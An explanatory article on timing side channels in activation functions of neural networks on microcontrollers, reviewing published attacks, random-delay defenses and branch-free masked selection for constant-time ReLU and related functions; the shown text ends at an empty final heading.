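# Branch-free and masked selection in embedded machine-learning code: making running time independent of secret inputs

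## What can running time reveal about a neural network on a microcontroller?

Branch-free and masked selection are ways of writing a program so that its running time does not depend on the data it handles. Cryptographers have written code this way for decades because the time a computer takes to process a secret key can reveal the key. Since the late 2010s, security researchers have raised the same concern about neural networks on small embedded chips. Anyone who can measure the chip's running time precisely enough can learn something about the network's design, and sometimes about the data it processes.

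A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from a sensor or from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and puts the sum through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights and biases. The designer chooses f, the activation function. If f were linear, any number of layers would amount to one big weighted sum, so a network needs a nonlinear f to compute anything interesting. Five choices are common:

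| Function | Definition | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 |
| sigmoid, S(x) | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.159 | 0.841 |
| Swish | x · S(x) | −0.269 | 0.731 |

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, S(x), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, maps it into the range from −1 to 1. In GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU and Swish are both shaped like ReLU with a rounded corner. Swish has a more general form, x · S(βx), but β = 1 is the usual choice. ReLU needs one comparison, while the other four need an exponential or something that takes about as much computation, and this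 is the source of most of the timing problems.

### The chip and its clock

A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip, with a processor, memory and connections to sensors and radios. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) lists wearables, smart-home devices and cryptocurrency hardware wallets among the devices that use microcontrollers. The processor runs in step with a clock, and engineers measure running time in clock ticks, called cycles. At 84 MHz, a cycle lasts about 12 nanoseconds.

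Many microcontrollers have a single core and lack the layered caches that make a desktop processor's timing erratic, so the same instructions on the same data take almost the same number of cycles every time. This predictability helps engineers write control software that meets its deadlines. With so little noise, an eavesdropper can also detect a difference of two cycles.

A branch is an instruction that makes the processor continue at one of two places in the program, depending on a condition. If the condition involves a secret, the program has secret-dependent control flow, and its two paths rarely take the same time. In the textbook example, a password check that stops at the first wrong character runs longer when more of the leading characters are right, so an attacker can work out the password one character at a time. Running time is then a side channel, a physical or timing effect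 of a computation that carries information about the data or the program. Power use and electromagnetic emission are also side channels.

### What there is to hide

The time an activation function takes to run can reveal which function a layer uses. It can also reveal the function's input value, or at least the range that value fell in.

Companies care about the function because it is part of the model, and models are expensive. Batina and colleagues note that laboratories evaluating the security of payment products train their own networks for this work and treat them as intellectual property. Manufacturers can block a device's debugging port and prevent anyone from reading its program memory, so an owner may reasonably expect to sell a device without giving away the model inside it. Exposing a model can also threaten privacy, since a network trained on medical records can retain traces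 of them in its weights. An attacker who knows the model can also more easily alter inputs to make it produce wrong outputs.

The input values matter more to the person wearing the device. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) gives the example of a fitness tracker that classifies its wearer's heart signal. The tracker feeds raw sensor readings directly into the first layer, so anything that leaks there is close to medical data.

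Knowing which activation function f a layer uses reveals little by itself. With five candidates, it amounts to at most 2.3 bits per layer, and designers choose ReLU so often that a guess would frequently be right. But an attacker who has already worked out a layer's weights still needs f to compute the layer's output, which is the input to the next layer, so a wrong f makes all later results wrong.

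Running time can reveal whether the value passed to a ReLU is positive, which is only one bit. But a network evaluates its activation function once per neuron, often thousands of times per input, and each evaluation can leak its own bit.

### Where the differences come from

*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary ReLU as a comparison that produces true or false, followed by a conditional branch that picks the instructions to run. The comparison is harmless, but the branch may take longer when the processor jumps than when it carries straight on, partly because the chip fetches instructions from flash memory in advance and a jump can waste them. The two routes may also contain different instructions, one storing a zero and the other copying the input.

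Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, report that when ReLU is written as a plain if/else on the ARM Cortex-M4, a widely used 32-bit processor core, the branch takes either one cycle or three. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, timed ReLU on another Cortex-M4 board and found two clusters of running times about 0.3 microseconds apart. At the board's clock speed of 7 MHz, that is about two cycles, which matches the difference in the first study.

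Whether positive or negative inputs take longer depends on the code and the chip. Positive inputs took longer on the Cortex-M4 boards, but Maji and colleagues found that they took fewer cycles than negative ones on the 8-bit ATmega328P, the chip of the Arduino Uno hobby board. Some versions of ReLU take the same time for both. For example, the compiler that Tyvodar and colleagues used turned ReLU into a conditional move, an instruction that either copies a value or does nothing, with no jump.

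The exponential function has many more possible paths through its code. Software usually computes eˣ by writing x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r is small, so that eˣ = 2ᵏ · eʳ. Multiplying by 2ᵏ takes almost no time in binary, and a short polynomial or ratio of polynomials gives eʳ. Finding k takes some computation, so the standard versions have shortcuts for inputs where they can skip it.

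The branches are visible in the source code. In Android's *e_expf*, the program takes different paths depending on whether the size of x is above half of ln 2 (about 0.35) and whether it is below one and a half times ln 2 (about 1.04). In the middle band, k can only be 1 or −1, so a subtraction is enough; above it, the program has to calculate k. The inputs 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, all ordinary sums for a neuron, therefore go through three different stretches of code. Debian's *ef_exp.c*, from a C library for embedded systems, starts with early exits for infinities, invalid numbers and inputs so large that the result would overflow.

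Machine-learning frameworks inherit all this. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, surveyed the common activation functions and found an exponential inside sigmoid, tanh and several relatives of ReLU. They also found that TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for small devices, adds branches of its own. Its sigmoid first checks the size of the input and returns 1 for some inputs. They ran the code in a protected region of an Intel processor and watched which memory pages it touched. The results are good evidence that there are different paths through the code and that an observer can tell them apart, but they don't include cycle counts for a microcontroller.

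If the shortcuts cause the timing pattern, the pattern should depend on how the library computes the function, not on the function itself. Takatoi, Sugawara and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Simple Electromagnetic Analysis Against Activation Functions of Deep Neural Networks*. Batina and colleagues had reported that sigmoid and tanh produce visibly different plots of running time against input, with tanh's being more symmetric. Takatoi and colleagues reproduced both patterns on a simulated Arduino Uno, using the tanh and exponential functions from the C++ standard library. They then computed tanh from the exponential instead, through the identity tanh(x) = 2 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1. Tanh's distinctive pattern disappeared, and its timing became very difficult to tell apart from sigmoid's.

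An attacker's reference timings apply only to the library they were measured on. If a defender can change the timing signature by rewriting one line, they can perhaps also remove it.

### What constant-time code requires

Cryptographers' remedy for such leaks is constant-time code, in which secrets must not influence which branches the program takes, which memory addresses it uses, or how long its instructions take. Despite the name, the code need not take the same time on every machine.

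The ban on secret-dependent branches follows from the points above. Memory addresses matter because read time depends on the address on many processors, and because an observer can sometimes see directly which addresses a program accesses. The rule about instructions is the easiest to overlook. Integer division often takes longer for some operands than for others. On the ATmega328P, which has no floating-point hardware, Maji and colleagues found that even how long a multiplication takes depends on the digits of the two factors.

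In 2019, Batina and colleagues considered the exponential and division in sigmoid and tanh hard to compute in constant time, and warned that trying to do so might make the code much slower.

The cryptographic rule is also not quite enough for neural networks. It protects only data, on the assumption that the program is public, but the choice of activation function is part of the program and may be secret. Suppose ReLU always took exactly 12 cycles and tanh always took exactly 403. Both would count as constant-time, and their running times would reveal nothing about their inputs, but an observer could identify the function from a single measurement. Hiding the function as well requires different functions to take the same time.

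### What researchers have recovered

Batina and colleagues, whose work drew attention to the problem, set out to reconstruct whole networks, not just their activation functions, on two chips, the ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. Their passive attacker feeds the device known inputs, sees the outputs, and measures time and electromagnetic emission without disturbing the computation. They recovered the activation functions, the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and the weights.

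The reconstructed networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, the original classified 98.16% of test images correctly and the reconstruction 98.15%. For a small network that sorts color photographs into ten classes, the figures were 78.47% and 78.11%.

The attackers used running time only to identify the activation functions, and recovered the weights and the layout from electromagnetic measurements. A defense that hides timing would have stopped them from identifying the activation functions this way, but they could still have recovered the rest.

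Two studies from 2021 relied more on timing. Maji and colleagues used only timing and simple power measurements to recover both the parameters and the inputs of networks on three kinds of microcontroller. Nakai and colleagues used only processing time to find slightly altered images that a network on a microcontroller misclassified. They then made the activation functions run in constant time, which confirmed that variation in those functions' timing had made the attack possible.

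### Who is watching, and what they see

Tyvodar and colleagues assume an attacker who can observe only how long activation functions take to run, either at the device itself or indirectly, through repeated measurements. He may also have profiled the target beforehand by timing known functions and building a statistical model of each to compare with the unknown one. He wants to tell the functions apart and, more generally, to learn how the network works inside.

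Timing individual function calls from outside the device is harder than timing a whole run, so it is generous to assume that an attacker can do it. Batina and colleagues read the times from electromagnetic traces, after opening the chip packages to get a clean signal. Breier and colleagues had the program itself raise an electrical signal just before and after each call, and Tyvodar and colleagues used a cycle counter built into the chip. Such precise measurements are right for testing a defense, since code that shows no timing variation under a perfect clock will show none under a worse one. They tell us less about how easily a stranger could collect the same timings from a finished product. However, the processing times that Nakai and colleagues used covered the whole computation from input to output, so an attacker may not always need to time individual calls.

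As a baseline, Tyvodar and colleagues timed unprotected versions of three functions on a Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz, with compiler optimization on, hardware floating point, and interrupts disabled to avoid disturbing the cycle count. Over inputs from −8 to 8, ReLU took about 12 cycles, the sigmoid about 221 and tanh about 403. ReLU stayed close to 12 cycles throughout, while the sigmoid and tanh varied visibly in the middle of the range, where one would expect variation from the shortcuts in a typical library exponential.

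The unprotected code leaks information about both the activation function and its input. Running times differ by hundreds of cycles between functions, which is enough to identify the function. For sigmoid and tanh, the running time also reveals information about the input, while for this ReLU implementation it reveals little about the input.

The exact figures do not travel well, as a comparison with the earlier measurements makes clear (times in microseconds, averages or typical values):

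| Measurement | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues, ATmega328P, inputs −2 to 2 | 5.98 | 189 | 185 |
| Takatoi and colleagues, ATmega328P | 13.8 | 191 | 204 |
| Breier and colleagues, Cortex-M4 at 7 MHz, inputs −2 to 2 | 20.7 | 449 | 517 |
| Tyvodar and colleagues, Cortex-M4 at 84 MHz, inputs −8 to 8 | 0.143 | 2.63 | 4.80 |
| Tyvodar and colleagues, same chip, inputs −500 to 500 | 0.107 | 1.92 | 1.87 |

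ReLU is always the fastest, by a factor of at least 13. Which of sigmoid and tanh is faster differs between two studies of the same 8-bit chip, and also between two experiments by the same team. Differences in clock speed don't explain all of the variation in running time. Breier and colleagues measured about 3,600 cycles for tanh, nine times the 2026 figure on the same type of core. They had turned compiler optimization off, which probably explains part of the difference.

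In the last row, tanh falls from 403 cycles to an average of 157, probably because of the inputs. Tyvodar and colleagues sampled the wide range at whole numbers, so only 17 of the 1,001 inputs lay between −8 and 8. For nearly all the others, tanh is so close to 1 or −1 that a library can return the answer early. The inputs cannot be the only cause, because ReLU has no such shortcut and also fell, from 12 cycles to 9, so something in the build or the measurement must have changed too.

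The wide-range experiment also included GELU and Swish. Single calls took 121 to 212 cycles for the sigmoid, 122 to 225 for tanh, and 134 to 235 for Swish. GELU averaged 103 cycles but once took 503. A single timing of 150 cycles could therefore come from any of several functions, and only ReLU, at a steady 9 cycles, can be identified from one timing. To identify the others, the attacker needs repeated timings and profiles made in advance, which is why the threat model assumes both.

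## Do random delays hide the difference?

The least intrusive way to disguise an activation function's running time is desynchronization, which leaves the function's code unchanged and makes the chip wait for a random time on every call. It needs no new mathematics, and a programmer can apply it to any function in an existing library.

The idea of adding random delays comes from smart cards. Someone who studies a card's power use has to know when the operation of interest happens to line up many recordings at that moment, and random delays disrupt that alignment. Programmers usually create the delays by placing loops that do nothing useful at several points in the program. Coron and Kizhvatov (2009), in *An Efficient Method for Random Delay Generation in Embedded Software*, class random delays as a hiding defense, which adds noise to what an observer records "while not eliminating the informative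 signal itself".

On a smart card, random delays mainly have to hide when an operation happens. An activation function instead leaks information through how long it takes to run, and adding a random delay doesn't remove that running time from the total.

### A random wait on every call

Breier and colleagues added a random delay to every call of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh on their Cortex-M4 board. They drew the delays from a normal distribution, or bell curve, because any programming language can easily generate one. The mean and variance define the distribution, and the variance measures how widely the values scatter. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

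They chose the mean so that the fastest calls could take as long as the slowest. The fastest group of ReLU calls averaged 0.0206 milliseconds and the slowest group of tanh calls 0.59 milliseconds, so they set the mean delay to 0.6 milliseconds. The variance had to be large enough to blur the clusters of running times that different inputs produce. They set it to 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ s², reasoning that it should have the same order of magnitude as the gap between the longest and shortest running times. This is only a rule of thumb, because it compares a gap in seconds with a variance in squared seconds and would give a different delay if the times were measured in milliseconds.

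The published settings are also inconsistent. A variance of 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ s² means a standard deviation of about 3.2 milliseconds, five times the stated mean of 0.6 milliseconds. A normal distribution with those settings would produce a negative delay, which is impossible, about four times in ten. In the results, protected calls took 6.3 to 6.8 milliseconds on average and never less than 2.69, which implies a mean delay of about 6 milliseconds. The text probably contains an error, but anyone reproducing the defense has to guess the settings.

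With the delays in place, the plots of running time against input turned into clouds with no visible pattern. Breier and colleagues then ran a leakage t-test, a standard check in this field. For each activation function, they timed 5,000 runs of a network on one fixed input and 5,000 runs on random inputs, and computed

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(σₓ²/5000 + σᵧ²/5000)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average times of the two groups, and σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances. The numerator is the difference between the averages, and the denominator estimates how much that difference would vary by chance. By convention, |t| above 4.5 counts as leakage; if the true averages were equal, chance would produce such a value about once in 150,000 tests. The test found leakage in the unprotected functions, but with the delays, |t| stayed below 4.5 for all three.

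The delays are very long compared with the functions they protect. With the delay, a ReLU call takes 6.3 milliseconds instead of 0.02, about 300 times as long. But Breier and colleagues point out that the activation function is a small part of a neuron's work. In VGG-19, an image-recognition network far too large for this kind of chip, each output neuron adds up 4,096 products. Those multiplications and additions would take about 90 milliseconds on their board. They estimate that the delay lengthens the neuron's computation by 2.6% to 11%, though the lower figure is 2.8% in the abstract.

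That estimate understates the slowdown for neurons with fewer inputs, because each neuron gets one delay however few inputs it has. In the handwritten-digit network that Batina and colleagues reconstructed, most hidden neurons have 200 inputs. At the same speed, the arithmetic for 200 inputs would take less than 5 milliseconds, which is shorter than the average delay, so the delay would more than double the neuron's average running time.

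### A second test, with many timings

In 2026, Tyvodar and colleagues tested whether such delays withstand an attacker who has already profiled the device. On their own board, they first timed each of the same three functions without protection on 8,000 random inputs between −8 and 8. They then used these times to choose settings for a random, non-negative delay that would make the functions look alike in plots. With the delay added, the functions could no longer be told apart by eye.

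They then collected 10,000 timings of each protected function and summarized each set by its mean and variance:

| Protected function | Mean (µs) | Variance (µs²) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.96 | 20.3 |
| Sigmoid | 12.38 | 20.6 |
| Tanh | 14.52 | 20.6 |

Such a summary is called a template. The researchers scored how well each template fitted a whole series of new timings from an unknown function.

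The variances are almost equal, so the spread of the timings hardly distinguishes the functions. The means differ by a little over 2 microseconds from one function to the next, while the standard deviation is about 4.5 microseconds, so a single timing of 12 microseconds could easily come from any of the three. But after about 2,000 measurements, the score of the correct function separated from the other two, whichever function it was. The 2,000 figure is rough because Tyvodar and colleagues report where the scores separate, not how often the attack would misidentify the function.

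### Why averaging defeats the delay

Each delay is independent of the ones before it, so over many calls the long and short delays largely cancel, and their average settles close to the delay's mean. That mean is the same for every function. The function's own running time is part of every measurement, so it doesn't cancel. The delays therefore raise all the averages by about the same amount and leave the differences between them nearly unchanged.

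The gaps are visible in the published averages of both studies. The last two columns show how much longer sigmoid and tanh took than ReLU:

| Study | Delay | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues | none | 0.43 ms | 0.50 ms |
| Breier and colleagues | random | 0.41 ms | 0.50 ms |
| Tyvodar and colleagues | none | 2.49 µs | 4.66 µs |
| Tyvodar and colleagues | random | 2.42 µs | 4.56 µs |

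In both studies, the gaps with the delay are within a few percent of the gaps without it. In 2023, Breier and colleagues published the averages behind the first two rows (6.31, 6.72 and 6.81 milliseconds with the delay) next to plots that they described as indistinguishable. The plots look alike because a difference of half a millisecond is hard to see among points spread over seven milliseconds.

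### How the 2023 defense passed its test

Both results can be right, because the two studies compared different things. For each function (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh), Breier and colleagues compared running times on a fixed input with running times on random inputs. The low |t| means they found no sign, in 10,000 runs per function, that the average time still depended on the input. They did not test ReLU against tanh, which is the comparison that matters for identifying the function. They relied on the plots for their claim that the delay also hides the type of function.

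Even for the inputs tested, a pass does not show that there is no difference. Mikulec, Breier and Hou, two of whom had also worked on the 2023 defense, stress this limitation in *Beyond TVLA* (2026). For a given gap between two averages, t tends to grow as measurements are added, so code can pass with 5,000 runs per group and fail with many more. A large random delay makes passing easier because it increases the variances in the denominator of t without changing the difference in the numerator.

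The t-test also compares only averages, so it can miss a difference in spread or shape between two sets of measurements. Mikulec and colleagues found such a difference in the power use of a network that did its multiplications in random order. In one comparison, with 25,000 recordings per group, |t| stayed below 4.5 throughout, but a test that compares whole distributions found leakage at three points in time. These were power recordings, so they don't prove that the 2023 timings contain a similar difference, but the t-test could miss one there too.

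### What a delay buys

Cryptographers have known the limits of random delays since the 1990s. Kocher writes in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly as the square of the noise. Suppose an attacker can break a computation with 1,000 timings when the running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. A random delay with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise a hundred times larger, so the attacker needs about 10 million timings. That is probably more than most attackers can gather, though Kocher adds that cryptographers would not usually consider it an adequate margin. The delay would also slow each operation by several seconds on average, because a delay can't be negative and its mean must therefore be several times its standard deviation.

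Tunstall and Benoit (2007), in *Efficient Use of Random Delays in Embedded Software*, call random delays a "mild countermeasure" that cannot prevent an attack but can make it too slow to be practical. That description seems to fit the 2026 result too. One clean timing is enough to tell ReLU from tanh without the delay, but with it the attacker needed about 2,000, on top of 10,000 per function to build the templates. Whether 2,000 is a serious obstacle depends on what the attacker can time. An attacker who can time individual calls may collect that many while the network processes a single input, but one who has to get each timing from a finished product may give up.

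The figure of 2,000 is also specific to the delays that Tyvodar and colleagues chose, which resemble those of the 2023 scheme but follow a different distribution. The chip speed and compiler settings differed too. A wider spread of delays would have required more measurements, but it would also have slowed the code more. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found the same trade-off on servers that run large language models, where random delays nearly hid the timing difference only when they averaged about ten times its size or more.

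Designers can make the running time vary more for the same loss of speed. Independent delays partly cancel within a run, so the more of them a program contains, the less their total varies relative to its length. Coron and Kizhvatov made the delays within a run depend on one another by drawing them from a range that shifts randomly from run to run. Relative to the average slowdown, the total of 10 delays then varied more than twice as much as with independent delays, and the total of 100 more than six times as much. They designed this method to protect encryption against power analysis, and it still only adds noise. An observer who records power use may also be able to see the delay itself. Tunstall and Benoit show recordings in which the waiting loop appears as a repeating pattern.

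Delays probably protect the input data better than they protect the choice of activation function. Averaging works only if the secret stays the same from one measurement to the next, and Kocher notes that his attack fails if the device picks a new secret for each operation. A layer's activation function stays the same for as long as the model is in use, but a fitness tracker's sensor readings keep changing and don't repeat exactly, so an attacker can't time the same input many times. The timing differences between inputs are also mostly smaller than those between functions. For ReLU on the 2023 board, the difference between inputs was 0.3 microseconds, while the delay varied by several milliseconds. The protection is weaker if an attacker can feed the device the same input repeatedly.

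If two functions take exactly the same number of cycles for every input, a million timings reveal no more than one. Kocher called equal running time the most obvious defense against timing attacks, but warned that it is hard to achieve in software because compiler optimizations, memory caches and instruction timings can reintroduce variation.

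## How does a bit mask choose a result without a branch?

In masked selection, the program computes every result it might need, then uses bit masks (words that are all ones or all zeros) to keep one result and erase the others. The processor runs the same instructions in the same order whichever result it keeps, so the running time is the same.

### The selection formula

Suppose a program has to return a if some condition holds and b if it doesn't. An ordinary program tests the condition and jumps. The masked version goes through three steps:

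1. Compute both a and b.
2. Turn the condition into a mask m, all ones for true and all zeros for false.
3. Return (m AND a) OR (NOT m AND b).

AND, OR and NOT work on each bit separately. AND with a 1 leaves a bit as it was, and AND with a 0 clears it. NOT flips every bit, so one of m and NOT m is always all ones and the other all zeros. One candidate therefore survives intact, the other becomes zero, and OR with zero changes nothing. OpenSSL's *constant_time.h* (2025), a file of building blocks from a widely used cryptography library, contains this same formula. With 8-bit words, a = 123 and b = 20, it works out as follows:

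| Step | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| m | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| m AND a | 01111011 | 00000000 |
| NOT m AND b | 00000000 | 00010100 |
| OR of the two | 01111011 (123) | 00010100 (20) |

Arm's *Cortex-M4 Technical Reference Manual* (2010) lists one cycle each for AND, OR and "bit clear", which does the NOT and an AND in one instruction, so the final selection step takes three cycles once a, b and m are ready.

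A comparison normally produces a single 1 or 0. To make the mask, the program has to spread that bit across the whole word, which it can do by subtracting the bit from zero. Subtracting 1 gives −1, which processors store as a word of all ones, and subtracting 0 gives all zeros.

OpenSSL avoids even the ordinary comparison operator, which a compiler may implement with a branch. To test whether a is smaller than b, it computes a − b and checks the top bit of the result, which is usually 1 if a is smaller. This test can fail for large numbers. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 200 − 20 is 180, whose top bit is 1 even though 200 is larger than 20. OpenSSL's full formula corrects for such cases with a few more bitwise operations.

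### Floating-point numbers and longer lists

Activation functions mostly work on floating-point numbers, but languages such as C allow bitwise AND and OR only on integers. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Tyvodar and colleagues' program reads these 32 bits as an integer, applies the masks, and reads the result as a floating-point number.

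Reading a number's bits as an integer leaves the bits unchanged, whereas converting the number to an integer can change its value. For example, converting 1.5 gives 1 and loses the fraction, while reading its bits as an integer gives 1,069,547,520. That integer is meaningless as a quantity, but the program never does arithmetic with it. The masks only copy or clear bits, so the selected number comes out exactly as it went in. Tyvodar and colleagues restrict their method to finite numbers, which excludes infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the code for undefined results such as 0/0.

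Many functions need to choose among more than two candidates. A protected tanh, for instance, returns −1 for very negative inputs, 1 for very positive ones and a computed value in between. A program can give each candidate its own mask, make sure only one mask is all ones, and combine the masked candidates with OR.

OpenSSL uses this method to look up a table row without revealing which one it selects. It reads every row, masks each one, and combines the results. If two masks were all ones by mistake, the result would mix the bits of two candidates, so combining 1.5 and 2, for example, would give NaN.

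*Writing Constant-Time Code* (Jones, 2020) instead uses a chain of two-way selections. The program starts with the first table entry and, at each later one, keeps either the entry it already has or the new one. Both versions read the whole table, so the running time depends on the table's length but not on the selected entry's position.

### The price of computing everything

A masked program computes every candidate result, including those a branching program would skip. If there are two candidates, and one takes 100 cycles to compute and the other 300, every call takes at least 400 cycles.

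In *The Program Counter Security Model*, Molnar, Piotrowski and colleagues (2005) tested their tool for automatically removing secret-dependent control flow from C programs. It made two ciphers and a routine for modular exponentiation, a common operation in public-key cryptography, at most five times slower. The programs also needed up to twice as much stack space, the memory for temporary values.

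This should be less of a problem for neural networks, because their branches are mostly simple. Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) found in *Privado* that the input-dependent branches in Torch, a machine-learning framework, either assign a value to a variable or do nothing. The candidates are then just an old value and a new one, and the program usually already has both. Such branches appeared in 15 of Torch's 18 activation functions and in all three of its max-pooling functions, which keep the largest value in a small group. Their system automatically replaced the branches with conditional moves, with an average overhead of 17.18% on 11 networks.

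However, they counted sigmoid and tanh among the functions without input-dependent behavior because the formulas contain no condition. Spielman and colleagues later found a condition in the library exponential function used to compute them. Selecting a result with a mask does not remove branches from the code that computed it. Instructions whose running time depends on their operands cause the same problem. According to Arm, an integer division on the Cortex-M4 takes between 2 and 12 cycles depending on its operands, so a candidate result that needs one can leak information even if the program always computes it.

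Every candidate must also be safe to compute when the program doesn't need it. Programmers often use a branch to prevent an unsafe computation, for example to read a table entry only if its position is inside the table. Without the branch, the program always reads the entry, so a position outside the table may make it crash or fetch unrelated memory.

Floating-point arithmetic is easier to handle because dividing by zero normally produces an infinity or NaN, which a zero mask changes to zero. Where necessary, Tyvodar and colleagues also use masks to limit the input before the calculation, so that the program doesn't evaluate an approximation far outside the range where it could use the result.

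### ReLU in three operations

For ReLU, one of the two candidates is zero, so half of the selection formula drops out. Maji and colleagues write the function for 8-bit integers as

out = NOT(pa >> 7) AND pa

Here pa is the pre-activation (the neuron's weighted sum), and >> 7 shifts its bits seven places to the right. The top bit of a signed byte counts as −128, so −123, or −128 + 5, has the bits 10000101.

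| Step | pa = +123 | pa = −123 |
|---|---|---|
| pa | 01111011 | 10000101 |
| pa >> 7 | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| NOT(pa >> 7) | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| AND pa | 01111011 (123) | 00000000 (0) |

The formula needs no comparison because the sign bit already shows whether the input is negative, and the shift spreads that bit across the byte. This works only if the shift fills the empty places with copies of the sign bit. If it fills them with zeros, −123 becomes 00000001 after the shift and 11111110 after the NOT, and the function returns −124 instead of 0. Positive inputs would still give correct results, so a test without negative inputs would miss the error.

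Processors usually have instructions for both kinds of shift, but the C language doesn't guarantee that shifting a negative number right copies the sign. Kasper (2023) warns about this in a comment in *constant_time.h*, an OpenBSD copy of earlier OpenSSL code. The code below the comment avoids the problem by moving the top bit to the bottom of the word, so that the word equals 1 or 0, and subtracting the result from zero.

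Maji and colleagues timed their ReLU on three processors: the ATmega328P, the ARM Cortex-M0+, and a custom chip that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. They tested 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point, and 32-bit floating-point numbers. The table gives cycles for the ordinary version with positive, zero and negative inputs, followed by the masked version, which takes the same time for all three:

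| Chip | Fixed point, ordinary | Fixed point, masked | Floating point, ordinary | Floating point, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 10 / 7 / 7 | 19 | 68 / 56 / 61 | 36 |
| Cortex-M0+ | 2 / 1 / 1 | 9 | 90 / 88 / 87 | 10 |
| RISC-V | 3 / 2 / 2 | 6 | 56 / 77 / 57 | 6 |

Fixed-point ReLU became at least 1.9 times slower on every chip and up to nine times slower on the Cortex-M0+. The slowdown added at most 12 cycles per neuron.

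Floating-point ReLU became faster mainly because of a change in number format, and the mask contributed little. None of the three chips has floating-point hardware, so the ordinary version has to compare numbers in software. Maji and colleagues had already removed that comparison by replacing the floating-point format with one in which the program can use the sign directly. There is much less time to save on a chip with floating-point hardware. The ordinary ReLU took only about 12 cycles on Tyvodar and colleagues' Cortex-M4.

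### Replacing floating-point multiplication

Maji and colleagues changed the number format mainly to protect multiplication, whose running time had revealed weights and inputs. In floating point, every number has its own exponent, and the software has to return each result to standard form, which takes longer for some numbers than for others.

Their replacement uses one exponent for a whole layer, that of the largest weight, and stores every weight as a fixed-point number relative to it. If the largest exponent is 0, the weights 1.75 × 2⁰, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25. They treat the inputs in the same way. A weight then takes three bytes instead of four, and a multiplication takes the same time whatever the operands. The costs in cycles were:

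| Chip | One multiplication, floating point (average) | One multiplication, fixed point | 25 multiply-and-add steps, floating point | 25 multiply-and-add steps, fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 147.6 | 300 | 6,828 | 8,541 |
| Cortex-M0+ | 201.3 | 59 | 8,406 | 2,258 |
| RISC-V | 146.9 | 8 | 7,530 | 209 |

On the ATmega328P a multiplication took twice as long, probably because the chip's multiplier handles only 8 bits at a time. But additions became simpler, so the 25 steps together took only 25% longer. On the other two chips, which can multiply 32-bit numbers in hardware, the same 25 steps ran almost 4 and 36 times faster.

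The new format also loses some precision. A weight about a thousand times smaller than the largest has roughly ten fewer significant bits, because its leading bit is ten binary places lower. This is probably harmless for many networks, and Maji and colleagues mention the growing popularity of a format with only seven fraction bits.

### A different technique called masking

The ReLU mask can reveal the input's sign through power measurements, because it is all ones for one sign and all zeros for the other. Cryptographers defend against such measurements with a different technique that they also call masking, or secret-sharing masking.

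In secret-sharing masking, the program splits a value into random shares and computes on them separately. To hide 01111011, for example, it might draw the random byte 10110010 and store it with 11001001, which has a 1 wherever the other two bytes differ. Each share looks random on its own, and recovering the secret requires both. A bit mask only keeps the choice from changing which instructions run. It contains no randomness and hides nothing about the value it selects.

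### Letting the processor select

Some processors can also select a result with conditionally executed instructions. On ARM chips, a comparison sets flags, which are single bits that record its outcome, and a later instruction can depend on them. Microchip's *Conditional Execution* explains that if the condition fails, the instruction writes no result and leaves the flags unchanged. Arm likens a skipped instruction to a nop, an instruction that does nothing.

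The Cortex-M4's IT ("if-then") instruction can make up to four following instructions conditional (Bramley, 2013, *Condition Codes 3*). The conditional move in Tyvodar and colleagues' ordinary ReLU relies on it. The program loads a zero, compares x with it, and copies the outcome into the processor's flags. An IT instruction then sets the condition "less than", and the move after it replaces x with zero if that condition holds. The compiler produced this IT-and-move pair at every optimization level, even with optimization off.

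A skipped move should take as long as an executed one, since Arm's table lists one cycle for both a nop and a simple integer move. This reasoning would fail for an instruction that normally takes longer, such as a division. An IT instruction doesn't prove that the compiled program is free of branches, because the last instruction it makes conditional may be a branch, as Bramley notes.

Intel's desktop and server processors have a similar instruction, CMOV, which Grover and colleagues used in Torch. CMOV accesses no memory, whether or not its condition holds, when both values are in registers, the processor's small internal storage slots. Grover and colleagues say that AND and XOR (which marks the bits where two words differ) could be used instead.

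Conditional instructions are compact, but in C or C++ the compiler chooses whether to use them. Tyvodar and colleagues got regular timing from an ordinary conditional expression in ReLU, but not when they used the same style to select the limiting values of the other functions, so they wrote explicit masks for those. The compiled code still needs checking, because a compiler can recognize the mask pattern and replace it with a branch.

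### From cryptography to machine learning

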